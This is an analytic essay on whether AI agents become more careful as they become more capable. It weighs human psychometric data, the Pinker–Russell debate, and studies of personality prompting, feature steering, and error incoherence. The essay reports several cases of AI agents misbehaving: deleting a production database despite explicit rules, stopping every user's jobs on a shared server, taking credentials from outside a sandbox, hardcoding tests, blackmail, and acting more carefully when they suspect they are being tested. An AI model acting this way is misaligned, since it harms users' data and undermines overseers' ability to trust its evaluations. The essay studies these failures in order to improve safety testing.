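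Pinker and Russell debated the question in *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode. Pinker argued that AI that avoids such blunders "is just AI", much as building bridges that don't fall down is just building bridges. Russell objected that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish. If the word means that, the by-product view is true by definition, but we can't use it to predict whether the next system that writes excellent software will also be careful with people's files.

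Pinker's position is closer to the separate-disposition view than it sounds, because he accepts that being smart doesn't settle what an agent wants. He also points out that engineers who design a car to get from A to B quickly still install brakes and a steering wheel. But a more powerful engine doesn't come with better brakes. Pinker is relying on careful engineers to add them, so his comparison supports the separate-disposition view.

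Russell doubts that engineers can be careful enough. However many goals they include, they will leave out things nobody thought to mention, such as the colour of the sky. A powerful optimiser will tend to push those things to extremes if that helps with the goals it was given. Testing may not reveal what was left out. Intel tested its Pentium chip on a huge number of calculations and still missed a fault that caused errors in some divisions.

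In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise a related worry. They establish conditions under which an agent with a fixed, incomplete objective causes a catastrophe because it is extraordinarily competent, although simple or even random behaviour would be safe. Under those conditions, the reverse of the by-product view is true. The result depends heavily on the objective staying fixed, though, and Marklund and colleagues note that developers can typically correct an objective once they see it going wrong.

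Competence does make an agent more careful about things that affect its own goals. A skilled burglar, for example, takes care not to set off the alarm but takes none to avoid breaking a vase. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* likewise argues that more competent AI systems get better at pursuing their own goals, which may not be their users' goals. Pinker and Brooks are therefore probably right about errors that would spoil an agent's own plans, and the dispute is about harm that wouldn't affect those plans.

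Lawyers and philosophers usually distinguish two ways of taking unjustified risks, negligence and recklessness. A negligent agent is unaware of a risk it should have known about, while a reckless one is aware of the risk and doesn't take adequate precautions. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies this distinction to companies that build AI agents. Greater ability could prevent much negligence, because an abler agent foresees more, but it doesn't directly reduce recklessness.

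### What the human evidence rules out

The argument starts from conscientiousness but draws a conclusion about carefulness, which conscientiousness questionnaires measure only loosely. The rough estimate of the correlation between carefulness itself and ability was .1 to .25. More able people are therefore probably somewhat more careful, so the argument as it stands can't use a lack of correlation to show that carefulness isn't a by-product of ability.

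The argument still works when stated with numbers. At a correlation of .25, ability accounts for about 6% of the variance in carefulness (.25² = .0625). If ability fully determined how careful people are, the correlation would be about .67, even with a reliability of .90 for the ability test and only .50 for the measure of carefulness (√(.90 × .50) ≈ .67). Ability may therefore help people to be careful, but it falls far short of determining how careful they are.

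This does not yet show that care is a separate disposition. The other 94% could be a collection of habits, each tied to its own setting, so that someone who never skips a safety check at work might still drive home without a seat belt. The patient EVR adds some support for a separate disposition, since he lost his prudence but kept his test scores. However, his injury may also have damaged abilities that the tests missed.

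### When one agent becomes abler

Studies of people mostly compare one person with another. The question about AI is often what happens as an agent becomes more capable, and the answer could be different.

Write a person's carefulness as s + gA, where A is ability in standard deviations, g is the amount of care that each unit of ability brings, and s is everything else that affects care. If g is the same for everyone, the covariance between carefulness and ability across people is

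g + cov(s, A).

This is zero whenever cov(s, A) equals −g. Everyone could then become more careful as their ability grew, and the ablest people would still be no more careful than the rest. Suppose two apprentice electricians both check their wiring more often as they learn the trade. The quicker one started out checking less, because she had got through school without ever checking anything. By their third year she is the better electrician, but they check equally often.

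This would support the by-product view only if the two effects cancelled closely in most of the groups that researchers have studied. The obvious candidate for the opposing effect is compensation, in which less able people become more conscientious to keep up, but the evidence for it is weak and comes mainly from early adolescence. Also, if growing ability makes an agent careful by helping it see further ahead or understand what other people would mind, it should make more able people more careful too. Anyone who holds the by-product view has to explain what hides that difference.

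Human development gives evidence both for and against a link between ability and conscientiousness. Children become more capable and more careful as they grow up, but adults keep becoming more conscientious after their reasoning has begun to decline.

Neither comparison quite fits AI. When a company replaces a model with a more capable one, it usually also changes the training data and the rewards. The new model is more like a sibling with a different upbringing than like the same person after ten years of study.

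### Beyond the human range

The people in these studies also span a fairly narrow range of ability. The gap between an average person and a gifted one might be tiny compared with the gap between people and a future AI, and even a weak relation between ability and conscientiousness could matter over a large enough gap.

If ability and carefulness correlate at .25, the best guess is that someone two standard deviations above average in ability is half a standard deviation above average in carefulness. Extending this linear relationship to an agent 12 standard deviations above the human average in ability gives a best guess of three standard deviations above average in carefulness, which is more careful than about 99.9% of people. At a correlation of .11, the agent would be more careful than about 91% of people. At .01, the correlation between ability and conscientiousness as a whole, it would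 be more careful than only about 55%.

So a weak relation among people is compatible with a large effect in machines, but the human data can't support such an effect, because a line fitted to people might flatten or turn down just above the human range. Psychologists also define intelligence test scores by how people compare with one another, so "12 standard deviations above average" has no clear meaning where there are no people to compare. Pinker can't easily use this defence of the by-product view, because he told Russell that superintelligence is a dubious extrapolation from differences such as the one between a not-so-bright person and a smart one.

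A better reply doesn't depend on the shape of the line. Even if care does become reliable once an agent is able enough, this is reassuring only if agents reach that level of ability before they can cause a catastrophe.

Commenters on *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, argued over this order. Hua worries that the first AIs able to transform the world will be overconfident, and so might build a dangerous technology while sincerely believing it is safe. A commenter with the initials JG replied that a dangerous agent would have to succeed at many difficult subtasks and learn from its mistakes. JG argued that general overconfidence is easy to notice and takes almost no effort to correct, since the agent can just lower all its estimates, and that an agent that failed to do so would hardly be capable of much else.

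Another commenter, FS, thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that the first AIs capable of doing something dangerous would be much worse than people at learning from their mistakes. FS also pointed out that an agent can only correct its estimates where it can easily find out what happened. A third, Buck, took a middle position, saying that an AI capable of taking over could probably handle its own overconfidence, but that earlier and weaker AIs might strongly affect the situation in which it appears.

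JG is probably right about mistakes that affect the agent itself. An agent that keeps underestimating how long its work takes will miss deadlines and can learn from them. But an agent that wipes a stranger's files may never find out that the files mattered. Another reply in Hua's thread argues that overconfident AIs will probably fail partway through their own plans, which would give people some warning. That argument works for carelessness that ruins the plan, but much less well for carelessness that harms only bystanders.

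A catastrophe may also require less ability than people tend to assume. According to *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), most stories about an AI takeover feature an extremely capable AI because they assume that people would defend themselves reasonably well. If people respond badly, a less capable AI would be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a fairly limited system can have large consequences if it is widely used or has a critical job.

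### Whether AI agents resemble people

For the argument to carry over, AI agents only have to resemble people in one respect, which is that whatever makes them able doesn't also make them careful. They don't have to think or feel as people do.

The way AI agents are trained is a reason to doubt it. Someone who leaves a pan on the stove usually does no damage, and so learns little from the mistake. A developer can put an agent through the same situation thousands of times and lower its score whenever it forgets the pan. If training penalizes carelessness often enough, it will make the agent more careful as well as more capable.

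But training penalises only the errors that lower the score. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic's report on its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the example of a model that learns during training to "hardcode" tests, which means writing in the expected answers instead of a working program. The model may then do the same for real users. Anthropic checks its training tasks for flaws of this kind before using them. It found and fixed many but missed some, and Claude Mythos Preview trained on those.

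A developer might also raise ability and care together by working on both. The two could then be strongly correlated across AI models, though they aren't in people. This correlation wouldn't support the by-product view, because the developer's effort would be causing both. If a company stopped working on care, it could still make its models more capable, and the correlation would break down.

Early versions of the same model sometimes took what Anthropic calls reckless shortcuts, appearing to ignore common-sense or explicit safety limits. Anthropic changed the training several times to address this, and considers the problem greatly reduced in the final version but not eliminated. These changes shouldn't have been necessary if more capable models were automatically more careful. This isn't a controlled experiment, since later versions presumably had more training of every kind, but Anthropic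 evidently didn't think it could rely on greater ability alone to fix the problem.

Another reason to expect AI agents to resemble people is that their models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it by people, and may pick up human habits from it. Anthropic believes some Claude models have resorted to blackmail when acting as agents because they learned the behaviour from text and later training didn't suppress it enough. Hua considers overconfidence a natural trait for a model to acquire while learning to predict text, though the same training also teaches models to give accurate probabilities for the next word.

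Human text gives the argument only limited support. It describes brilliant, reckless surgeons, slow, meticulous clerks, and every other combination of ability and care, so a model trained on it could presumably imitate any of them. This suggests that a model can have ability without care, or care without ability, but it doesn't mean that the near-zero correlation found among people will reappear among models.

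The comparison may fail in a more basic way. A conscientiousness score relies on a person being roughly the same from week to week. Anthropic allows that a model may be better described as several agents, each appearing only in certain contexts. Such a model might be careful with a hospital's records and careless with a student's spreadsheet, so a single score for carefulness would combine agents that behave differently.

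### An agent that deletes data

The two views lead to different predictions about an agent whose training rewards it only for passing tests. Suppose a company asks such an agent to speed up a program that searches customers' orders. The agent can move old orders to an archive, which is fiddly, and the program then passes its tests 90% of the time. Or it can delete them, which is simple, and the program then passes 95% of the time. None of the tests checks whether the old orders still exist.

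On the by-product view, a competent enough agent would work out that the company wants to keep its records and would leave them alone, but on the separate-disposition view it might understand this and delete them anyway.

With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, deletion earns .95 on average and archiving earns .90. The reward doesn't depend on what the orders are worth to the company. Training will therefore push the agent towards deletion, and an agent that knows what the records are for receives the same reward as one that doesn't.

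The deletion may look like incompetence to an observer. The company could test this by telling the agent that losing any orders will count as a failure. If the agent then archives the orders without difficulty, it already had the ability, and the deletion reflected its typical performance rather than its maximum performance.

A developer could respond by adding a check for missing orders to some training tasks. If a share q of tasks has the check, and deletion always fails it, an agent that always deletes earns .95(1 − q). Archiving still earns .90, so it is the better policy once q exceeds 1 − .90/.95, or about 5.3%. The developer needs to check only about one task in nineteen, which makes it more plausible that training will produce care.

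However, this assumes the agent can't tell which tasks have the check. Suppose a tenth of them do. An agent that always deletes earns .855, and one that always archives earns .90. But an agent that can spot the check can archive when it is there and delete when it isn't, which earns .1 × .90 + .9 × .95 = .945. The extra ability has made the agent careful only when carelessness would reduce what it earns. So a method that worked on a less able agent can fail on one that is better at spotting checks.

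The example is deliberately extreme, and a supporter of the by-product view can fairly object that no sensible company trains agents this way. Real training also uses people's judgments and written instructions, and an agent can learn from human text that companies want to keep their customers' orders. Such an agent may well refuse to delete them even though no test would detect the deletion. If so, its care came from those other sources rather than from its skill at passing tests. Ability still helps, because a more able agent will recognise more of the cases in which records matter, but training has to supply the care that the agent applies in those cases.

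### "Can come apart" and "will come apart"

The argument has a weak conclusion and a strong one. The weak conclusion is that a very capable agent might be careless, because competence doesn't guarantee care. The strong conclusion is that capable agents will be careless unless someone specifically prevents it.

The weak conclusion is well supported, even without the evidence from people. Bostrom's thesis is about what could happen "in principle", so a single capable but careless agent is enough to establish it. An early version of Mythos Preview comes close to being one. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job on a shared server, it stopped every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. The warnings make simple ignorance unlikely, although the model may still have misjudged what its command would do.

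The strong conclusion needs much more support because it predicts what training will usually produce. That depends on what developers reward, how often they check, and what the models picked up from text, none of which the studies of people measured. The deletion example doesn't establish the strong conclusion either, because it shows only what one badly chosen reward would encourage.

People easily slip from one conclusion to the other. In his article, Russell moves from Bostrom's "could in principle" to the claim that the behaviour Brooks calls impossible is inevitable. He justifies this step by assuming that the best plan for achieving the machine's goals causes problems for people. A machine that follows the best plan would then cause those problems, but people disagree about how often this assumption holds for real goals.

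Developers can act on the argument without believing that very capable agents are usually careless. If such an agent might be careless, high scores on ability tests don't show that it is careful, so someone has to check that separately. Airlines also test the habits of brilliant pilots without believing that such pilots are usually reckless.

### Why a more careful agent can do more harm

Even if the by-product view were correct, more capable agents wouldn't necessarily be safer. The expected damage from an agent's accidents is the number of actions it takes, times the share that go wrong, times the damage per error, so an agent that errs less often can still do more harm if it acts more or if each error does more damage.

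| | More capable agent | Less capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Damage per error | 100 units | 10 units |
| Expected damage | 100 units | 5 units |

The more capable agent makes errors at one-fifth of the other agent's rate but does 20 times the damage, because it takes ten times as many actions and each error does ten times as much damage. To bring its expected damage down to the other agent's 5 units, its error rate would have to be 0.005%, a hundred times lower than the other agent's.

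If errors are independent, the more capable agent also has a 63% chance of making at least one error, compared with 39% for the less capable agent. But copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, in which case accidents would be less frequent but much larger.

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what the company intended, but also as probably the one that posed the greatest risk from misaligned behaviour. It explains this by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A seasoned guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places, and the guides' extra caution may not make up for this.

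The comparison first appeared in the model's system card, a document that describes a model and its testing, where Anthropic lists three ways capability adds to the risk. A more capable model does more harm when it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding. It tends to use methods that are harder for an ordinary user to follow. People are also tempted to watch it less, because they can usefully leave it to work alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, agrees that such a model will get more important work and less supervision, and expects it to find new ways to go wrong.

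The guide comparison is not evidence for the separate-disposition view, since ability and caution rise together in it. But it does undermine the comfort people take from the by-product view. FS asked in Hua's thread for an argument that AI agents will get better at avoiding severe accidents faster than they become able to cause them. For the by-product view to be reassuring, that claim would have to be true, and a falling error rate would establish only part of it.

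Developers can also reduce expected damage by limiting an agent's reach. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group of users and urged them not to deploy it where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. In the example above, cutting the damage per error from 100 units to 5 would lower the more capable agent's expected damage to 5 units, even if the agent were no more careful.

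## What tests of AI models show

Researchers can make an AI model answer ethical questions much worse while its knowledge scores barely fall. This is only weak evidence that ability alone doesn't produce good conduct. In most of the relevant experiments, researchers told a model to play a role and then gave it multiple-choice questions. Few experiments tested an agent on a job it could do carefully or carelessly, and none measured care and ability separately across enough models to show how strongly the two are correlated.

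### Telling a model to be careless

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tried to change one trait in a model and see what else changed. They put a personality description in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. To lower conscientiousness, they told the model to respond as someone "extremely messy, extremely irresponsible, extremely lazy", in a list of ten adjectives that ended with "extremely careless". The adjectives for high conscientiousness included orderly, responsible, hardworking and thorough.

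The study tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three from Meta's Llama family, on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. MMLU covers general knowledge and serves here as the measure of ability. TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and ETHICS tests its moral judgments. Another benchmark measures sycophancy by recording whether the model changes its answer when challenged. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers.

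The prompts changed how the models described themselves. On a 300-item personality questionnaire, GPT-4.1 rated its conscientiousness at about 4 out of 5 with no personality prompt, 5 with the high-conscientiousness prompt and 1.1 with the low-conscientiousness prompt. But the low-conscientiousness prompt also lowered its self-rated agreeableness by 1.3 points and raised its self-rated neuroticism by 1.4.

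Prompting three models to be low in conscientiousness lowered their scores on safety tests by between 20 and 40 percentage points. Their MMLU scores also fell substantially, so the results don't cleanly separate care from ability. Prompting for high conscientiousness had a much smaller effect. It raised scores on one part of the ETHICS benchmark by 3.5 points in GPT-4.1 and 6.9 in a large Llama model, and slightly lowered them in another Llama model.

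Fitz and colleagues then varied the tone of the prompts and the order of the adjectives. When they averaged the results, the gaps between high and low conscientiousness were smaller.

| Benchmark | Score, high conscientiousness | Score, low conscientiousness | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | .862 | .822 | 29% |
| ETHICS (everyday morality) | .692 | .549 | 46% |
| TruthfulQA | .799 | .665 | 67% |
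| WMDP (biology) | .849 | .823 | 17% |

In percentage points, the loss on everyday morality is more than three times the loss on general knowledge. The difference is smaller when measured by wrong answers, which rose by 46% on everyday morality and 29% on general knowledge. The size of the knowledge loss is also uncertain. A worked example in the same appendix, whose result Fitz and colleagues attribute to MMLU, uses scores of .846 and .700, which would make the loss on general knowledge as large as the loss on everyday morality.

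The largest change was in sycophancy. When someone disputed their answers, models told to be conscientious gave way in 29% of cases and models told to be careless in 76%. A model that gets fewer questions about dangerous biology right is, if anything, safer, so the WMDP result is hard to count as a loss of safety, although Fitz and colleagues do.

A prompt that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism came closer to worsening conduct without reducing ability. It lowered the everyday-morality score by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 (called GPT-4 in the discussion of results) and by 22 in the large Llama model. Both models lost less than 3 points on MMLU.

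That result is puzzling, because low conscientiousness on its own had lowered MMLU scores substantially. The large Llama model rated its conscientiousness at about 1 out of 5 under both prompts, yet only one of them substantially lowered its MMLU score. Perhaps a description only of laziness leads the model to give wrong answers to everything, while one that also includes cruelty and selfishness leads it to give immoral answers in particular. Low agreeableness may have caused most of the drop in the ethics scores, so the 26.4 points do not measure what conscientiousness contributes.

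Prompts for high extraversion affected honesty and knowledge more clearly as separate things. They lowered the three models' TruthfulQA scores by between 4.6 and 9.4 points, with very little effect on MMLU scores. But TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, which is a different failing from carelessness.

### Role-play

The simplest explanation of these results is that the models were acting. The prompt includes the instruction to "respond in a way that matches this description". A lazy and careless person would presumably get more general-knowledge questions wrong, so a model that plays such a person well will get more of them wrong too, even though it could still answer them correctly. Fitz and colleagues similarly describe more capable models as "better actors" and raise the possibility of sandbagging, or performing below one's ability.

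On this explanation, the model keeps its ability and its moral judgment even though its MMLU and ETHICS scores fall. The experiment shows that a model's typical performance depends on its instructions as well as on what it can do, but a model that answers carelessly when told to is still following instructions.

One way to test for role-play would be to keep the character description but tell the model to give the correct answer whatever its character would say. If the scores recovered, the model had the knowledge and judgment all along. If they stayed low, the description had done more than change which part the model played.

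The benchmarks also measure answers rather than actions. A surgeon who skips the instrument count could still get full marks on a written test about whether to do it. To learn whether a description makes an agent careless, researchers would have to give the agent a task with an optional safety check and see whether it does the check.

### Changing a feature inside a model

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity without telling it to play a character. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* with a small model of 8 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea.

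To find a feature for conscientiousness, Zhang and colleagues had another AI model write 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, such as a boss who needs a project finished by the end of the day. In one, the speaker organises the work to meet the deadline, and in the other, the speaker puts it off. Zhang and colleagues looked for features that were active much more often in one kind of sentence than the other, then added them to the studied model's activity, or subtracted them, while it answered questions.

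The second step was necessary because one feature was active in 88% of the conscientious sentences and 10% of the others, but changing it made almost no difference to what the model wrote. The feature finally chosen did affect the model's answers. In a questionnaire about everyday situations, the model picked the conscientious option 83% of the time with this feature turned down, 87% with no change and 90% with it turned up.

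Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, describe the same feature in the same model, with the same questionnaire scores, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. However, they report different strengths for the researchers' change to the feature, 5 in the earlier paper and 1 in the later one.

The scores most relevant to carefulness come from a test of social skills. On questions about managing responsibility, the model scored .45 with the feature turned down, .57 with no change and .62 with it turned up. Its scores for ethical competence, in the same order, were .44, .46 and .62.

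These figures probably rest on very few questions. The three responsibility scores match 25 right answers out of 56, 32 out of 56 and 34 out of 55. If those are the counts, the model got about two more answers right with the feature turned up, which could easily be chance, and about seven fewer with it turned down, which is more suggestive of a real effect.

The responsibility score also changed when Zhang and colleagues adjusted features for other traits. It rose to .66 when they turned down a feature for neuroticism, to .64 for openness, and to .63 for extraversion. Each change raised the score more than turning up conscientiousness did. If the test measured conscientiousness, the conscientiousness feature should have had the largest effect.

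The experiment also cannot show that responsibility changed while ability stayed the same, because Zhang and colleagues report no benchmark of general knowledge or reasoning. They do report that between 96% and 98% of the model's questionnaire answers remained usable. This suggests that the model had not started to produce nonsense, but a model can become worse at reasoning and still write clear sentences.

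Role-play also remains a possible explanation. The model learned from text by both diligent and lazy people, and the feature may affect which of them it imitates. The experiment does rule out that the model was obeying an explicit instruction.

### Whether models act as they describe themselves

Developers could measure a model's carefulness with a questionnaire if its description of itself predicted its behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models to see whether it does. They gave each model questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then tasks adapted from psychology.

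One task measured risk-taking by how many of 32 cards the model chose to turn over after being told that good cards win points and bad ones lose them. Other tasks measured stereotyping, whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, whether it stood by that confidence on reflection, and whether it changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. If the models' self-descriptions had nothing to do with their behaviour, about 5% should have been significant at the usual threshold, so there may have been some connection between the two. But research on people would have correctly predicted the direction of only 52% of the significant links, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

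The larger models did somewhat better. In a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, 82% of the links ran in the expected direction. The figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 68% and 64%, which could be due to chance. These results may not hold for current agents, because all of these models are much weaker than today's best and Han and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering.

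There is also a statistical reason to expect weak links. For the results on individual models, Han and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same model with different settings and default instructions. They also found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes its self-descriptions more stable. If those descriptions barely vary between runs, they can't explain much of the variation in the model's behaviour, which is range restriction again. Even if a model that always describes itself as careful is careful, this analysis would not detect it.

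Han and colleagues therefore also tried changing the models' self-descriptions. Telling models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable, but had only a weak and inconsistent effect on whether they gave in to a user's opinion. Telling them to be self-regulated raised their ratings of their own conscientiousness even more than those of their self-regulation, but did not reliably change how many cards they turned over.

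This seems to conflict with the large effects that Fitz and colleagues found. One difference is that Han and colleagues asked for virtues, while Fitz and colleagues got their largest effects by asking for vices. When Fitz and colleagues asked for high conscientiousness, they also saw little improvement. Assistants may already behave about as well as they can in such tests, so a prompt could worsen their behavior much more than it could improve it.

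Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 scales, such as obedient to rebellious and brave to careful. Most of the models they compared rated themselves closer to careful than to brave. The researchers also compared the ratings with what developers say about their models and with press reports of failures, including invented legal citations and an agent that deleted a company's database.

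The contrast does not show that self-ratings fail to predict behaviour, because Prama and colleagues did not measure how the 22 models behaved. A model that rates itself as careful and deletes one database in a million jobs might be describing itself accurately. To test whether self-ratings predict behaviour, researchers would need to measure how often each model fails and check whether the models that claim to be more careful fail less often.

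Prama and colleagues give a good reason to distrust the ratings. The same training shapes both a model's conduct and its answers about its conduct, so a developer who rewards a model for sounding responsible may get one that only sounds responsible. Questionnaires are only a modest guide to safety in people too, but the correlation of about .18 between conscientiousness and safe behaviour is at least in the expected direction.

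### Comparing models with one another

The human finding is about differences between people, so the closest equivalent would be a comparison of many models. In the best-known early comparison, from 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability. According to Fitz and colleagues, Ren's group warned of "safetywashing", in which people mistake an ordinary gain in capability for a gain in safety.

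This may not support the by-product view that care comes with competence, because a benchmark described as a safety test can still mostly measure ability. A model needs to know the facts to avoid repeating a popular falsehood, so a more knowledgeable model will do better on TruthfulQA even if it cares no more about honesty. Companies may also put more safety training into their most capable models.

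Fitz and colleagues argue that their results weaken the criticism, because a personality prompt can change a safety score while the knowledge score stays nearly the same. This shows that the safety score depends on something besides knowledge, but not that this other factor explains the differences between models. If a teacher told a class to do badly on a reading test, the scores would fall although everyone could read as well as before. On an ordinary day, the differences between pupils' scores might still come almost entirely from differences in reading ability.

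A better comparison would give many models the same practical jobs, count how often each one skips an easy and sensible check, and measure ability with separate tests. Even then, the estimate would be imprecise. With 22 models, the number Prama and colleagues studied, an observed correlation of .25 between care and ability would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.19 to .61. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so they would provide less information than 22 unrelated ones. The best estimate of the correlation between conscientiousness and ability in people draws on data from 345,165 people.

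### Erratic mistakes and consistent ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at the kind of errors models make as well as their number. A model can fail in the same way every time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or it can fail differently from one attempt to the next. To tell these apart, they ran each question at least 30 times in most of their experiments and split the error into two parts:

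error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error.

For example, suppose the model writes a program that should pass a test but fails it with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average score is 1 − p. The squared bias is p², the variance is p(1 − p), and the two add to p. Incoherence is therefore 1 − p. It is 0 for a model that always fails the test, and .9 for one that fails it one time in ten.

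On a single pass-or-fail test, rarer failures automatically count as more incoherent. The measure is more informative across many tests. If two models both fail 10% of the time overall, one that fails the same tenth of the tests every time has an incoherence of 0, while one that fails every test one time in ten has an incoherence of 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more erratic the longer the models spent reasoning or acting. Among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning were more erratic than those with shorter reasoning, though about equally accurate. The pattern therefore can't be fully explained by harder questions taking longer.

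Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors also became more consistent as the models grew. On the hardest questions, they tended to become more erratic, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate erratic failures, and they expect some of the harm AI causes to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

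However, erratic errors are different from careless ones. A model may work carefully on a very hard physics question and still guess a different answer each time. An agent that never backs up a database before changing it is consistently careless. Most of the tasks in this study also had a known right answer and nothing to damage. The results fit the idea that ability reduces mistakes without making an agent dependable, but they don't measure how careful the models were.

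The distinction between random and repeated errors matters especially for preventing accidents. If an agent chooses a harmful plan 10% of the time, and its errors are independent, asking it three times and taking the majority answer cuts the risk to 2.8%. Voting doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake every time. The vote also has to happen before the agent acts, because some actions, such as deleting records, may be impossible to undo.

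### Carelessness and disobedience in agents

In April 2026, a coding agent running on a Claude model deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to reports that Prama and colleagues cite. The agent had instructions never to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. It was apparently trying to fix a problem and decided on its own to delete a storage volume.

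It is hard to say whether this was carelessness or disobedience. The agent disobeyed if it remembered the rule and ran the command anyway, and it was careless if it lost track of the rule or didn't check what the volume contained. It could also have been both, since an agent can decide to break a rule and then not check what will happen.

Developers' own tests raise the same difficulty. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off test environment) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

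In Anthropic's figures, two related models differ more than tenfold in how often they go outside their limits. The later model did much better, as the by-product view predicts if that model is also more capable. But Anthropic had already changed its training to reduce reckless shortcuts in an earlier Mythos model, and similar work could explain this improvement. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI's decision is easier to interpret, because the company had strong commercial reasons to release its new model and evidently did not find that the model's abilities made it safe enough.

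None of these results measures carelessness alone. An agent that takes credentials from outside its sandbox may not have noticed the boundary, or may have noticed it and gone ahead anyway. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly found deception, which is deliberate, and trouble staying within authorised tasks, which may not be. The models that Fitz and colleagues told to be careless were following instructions.

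A test could distinguish carelessness from knowingly causing harm by giving the agent an easy way to find out about a danger. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a server, and one quick command would show who owns each file. An agent that deletes a colleague's files without running the command has been careless, while one that runs it, sees the colleague's name and deletes the files anyway has done so knowingly. Rewarding the agent for running the command might fix the carelessness, but it wouldn't stop an agent from knowingly deleting the files.

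### When a model suspects a test

People tend to try harder when they know someone is evaluating them, and AI agents may too. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. According to Anthropic, this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The effect could be large. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 80% of test scenarios and never oversteps its limits in those, but oversteps them in 15% of the others. A developer would measure a rate of 3%. If the agent suspected a test only 10% of the time in real use, it would overstep its limits 13.5% of the time there.

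Tests of disobedience are limited when an AI agent suspects it is being tested, because an agent that means to break the rules has a reason to wait until nobody is checking. The same suspicion limits tests of carelessness, even if the agent has nothing to hide. The agent may check its work more than usual, and the test then measures its maximum rather than its typical performance.

Tests can also overstate how often an agent misbehaves. An agent that believes a database is fake has no reason to protect it, and might delete records it would leave alone if it thought they were real. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent misbehaves at least as often in real use as it does in tests.

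To find out whether a model is more careful when it suspects a test, researchers could compare runs in which it mentions a possible test with runs in which it doesn't. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that make it suspicious may also differ in other ways, such as difficulty. A better method would be to write two versions of each job, one with obvious signs of a test and one with realistic detail, and randomly assign the agent one of them. If it skipped fewer safety checks in the obvious version, some of its care would depend on believing it was being watched. The difference would probably understate this effect, since some agents would recognize the realistic version as a test too.
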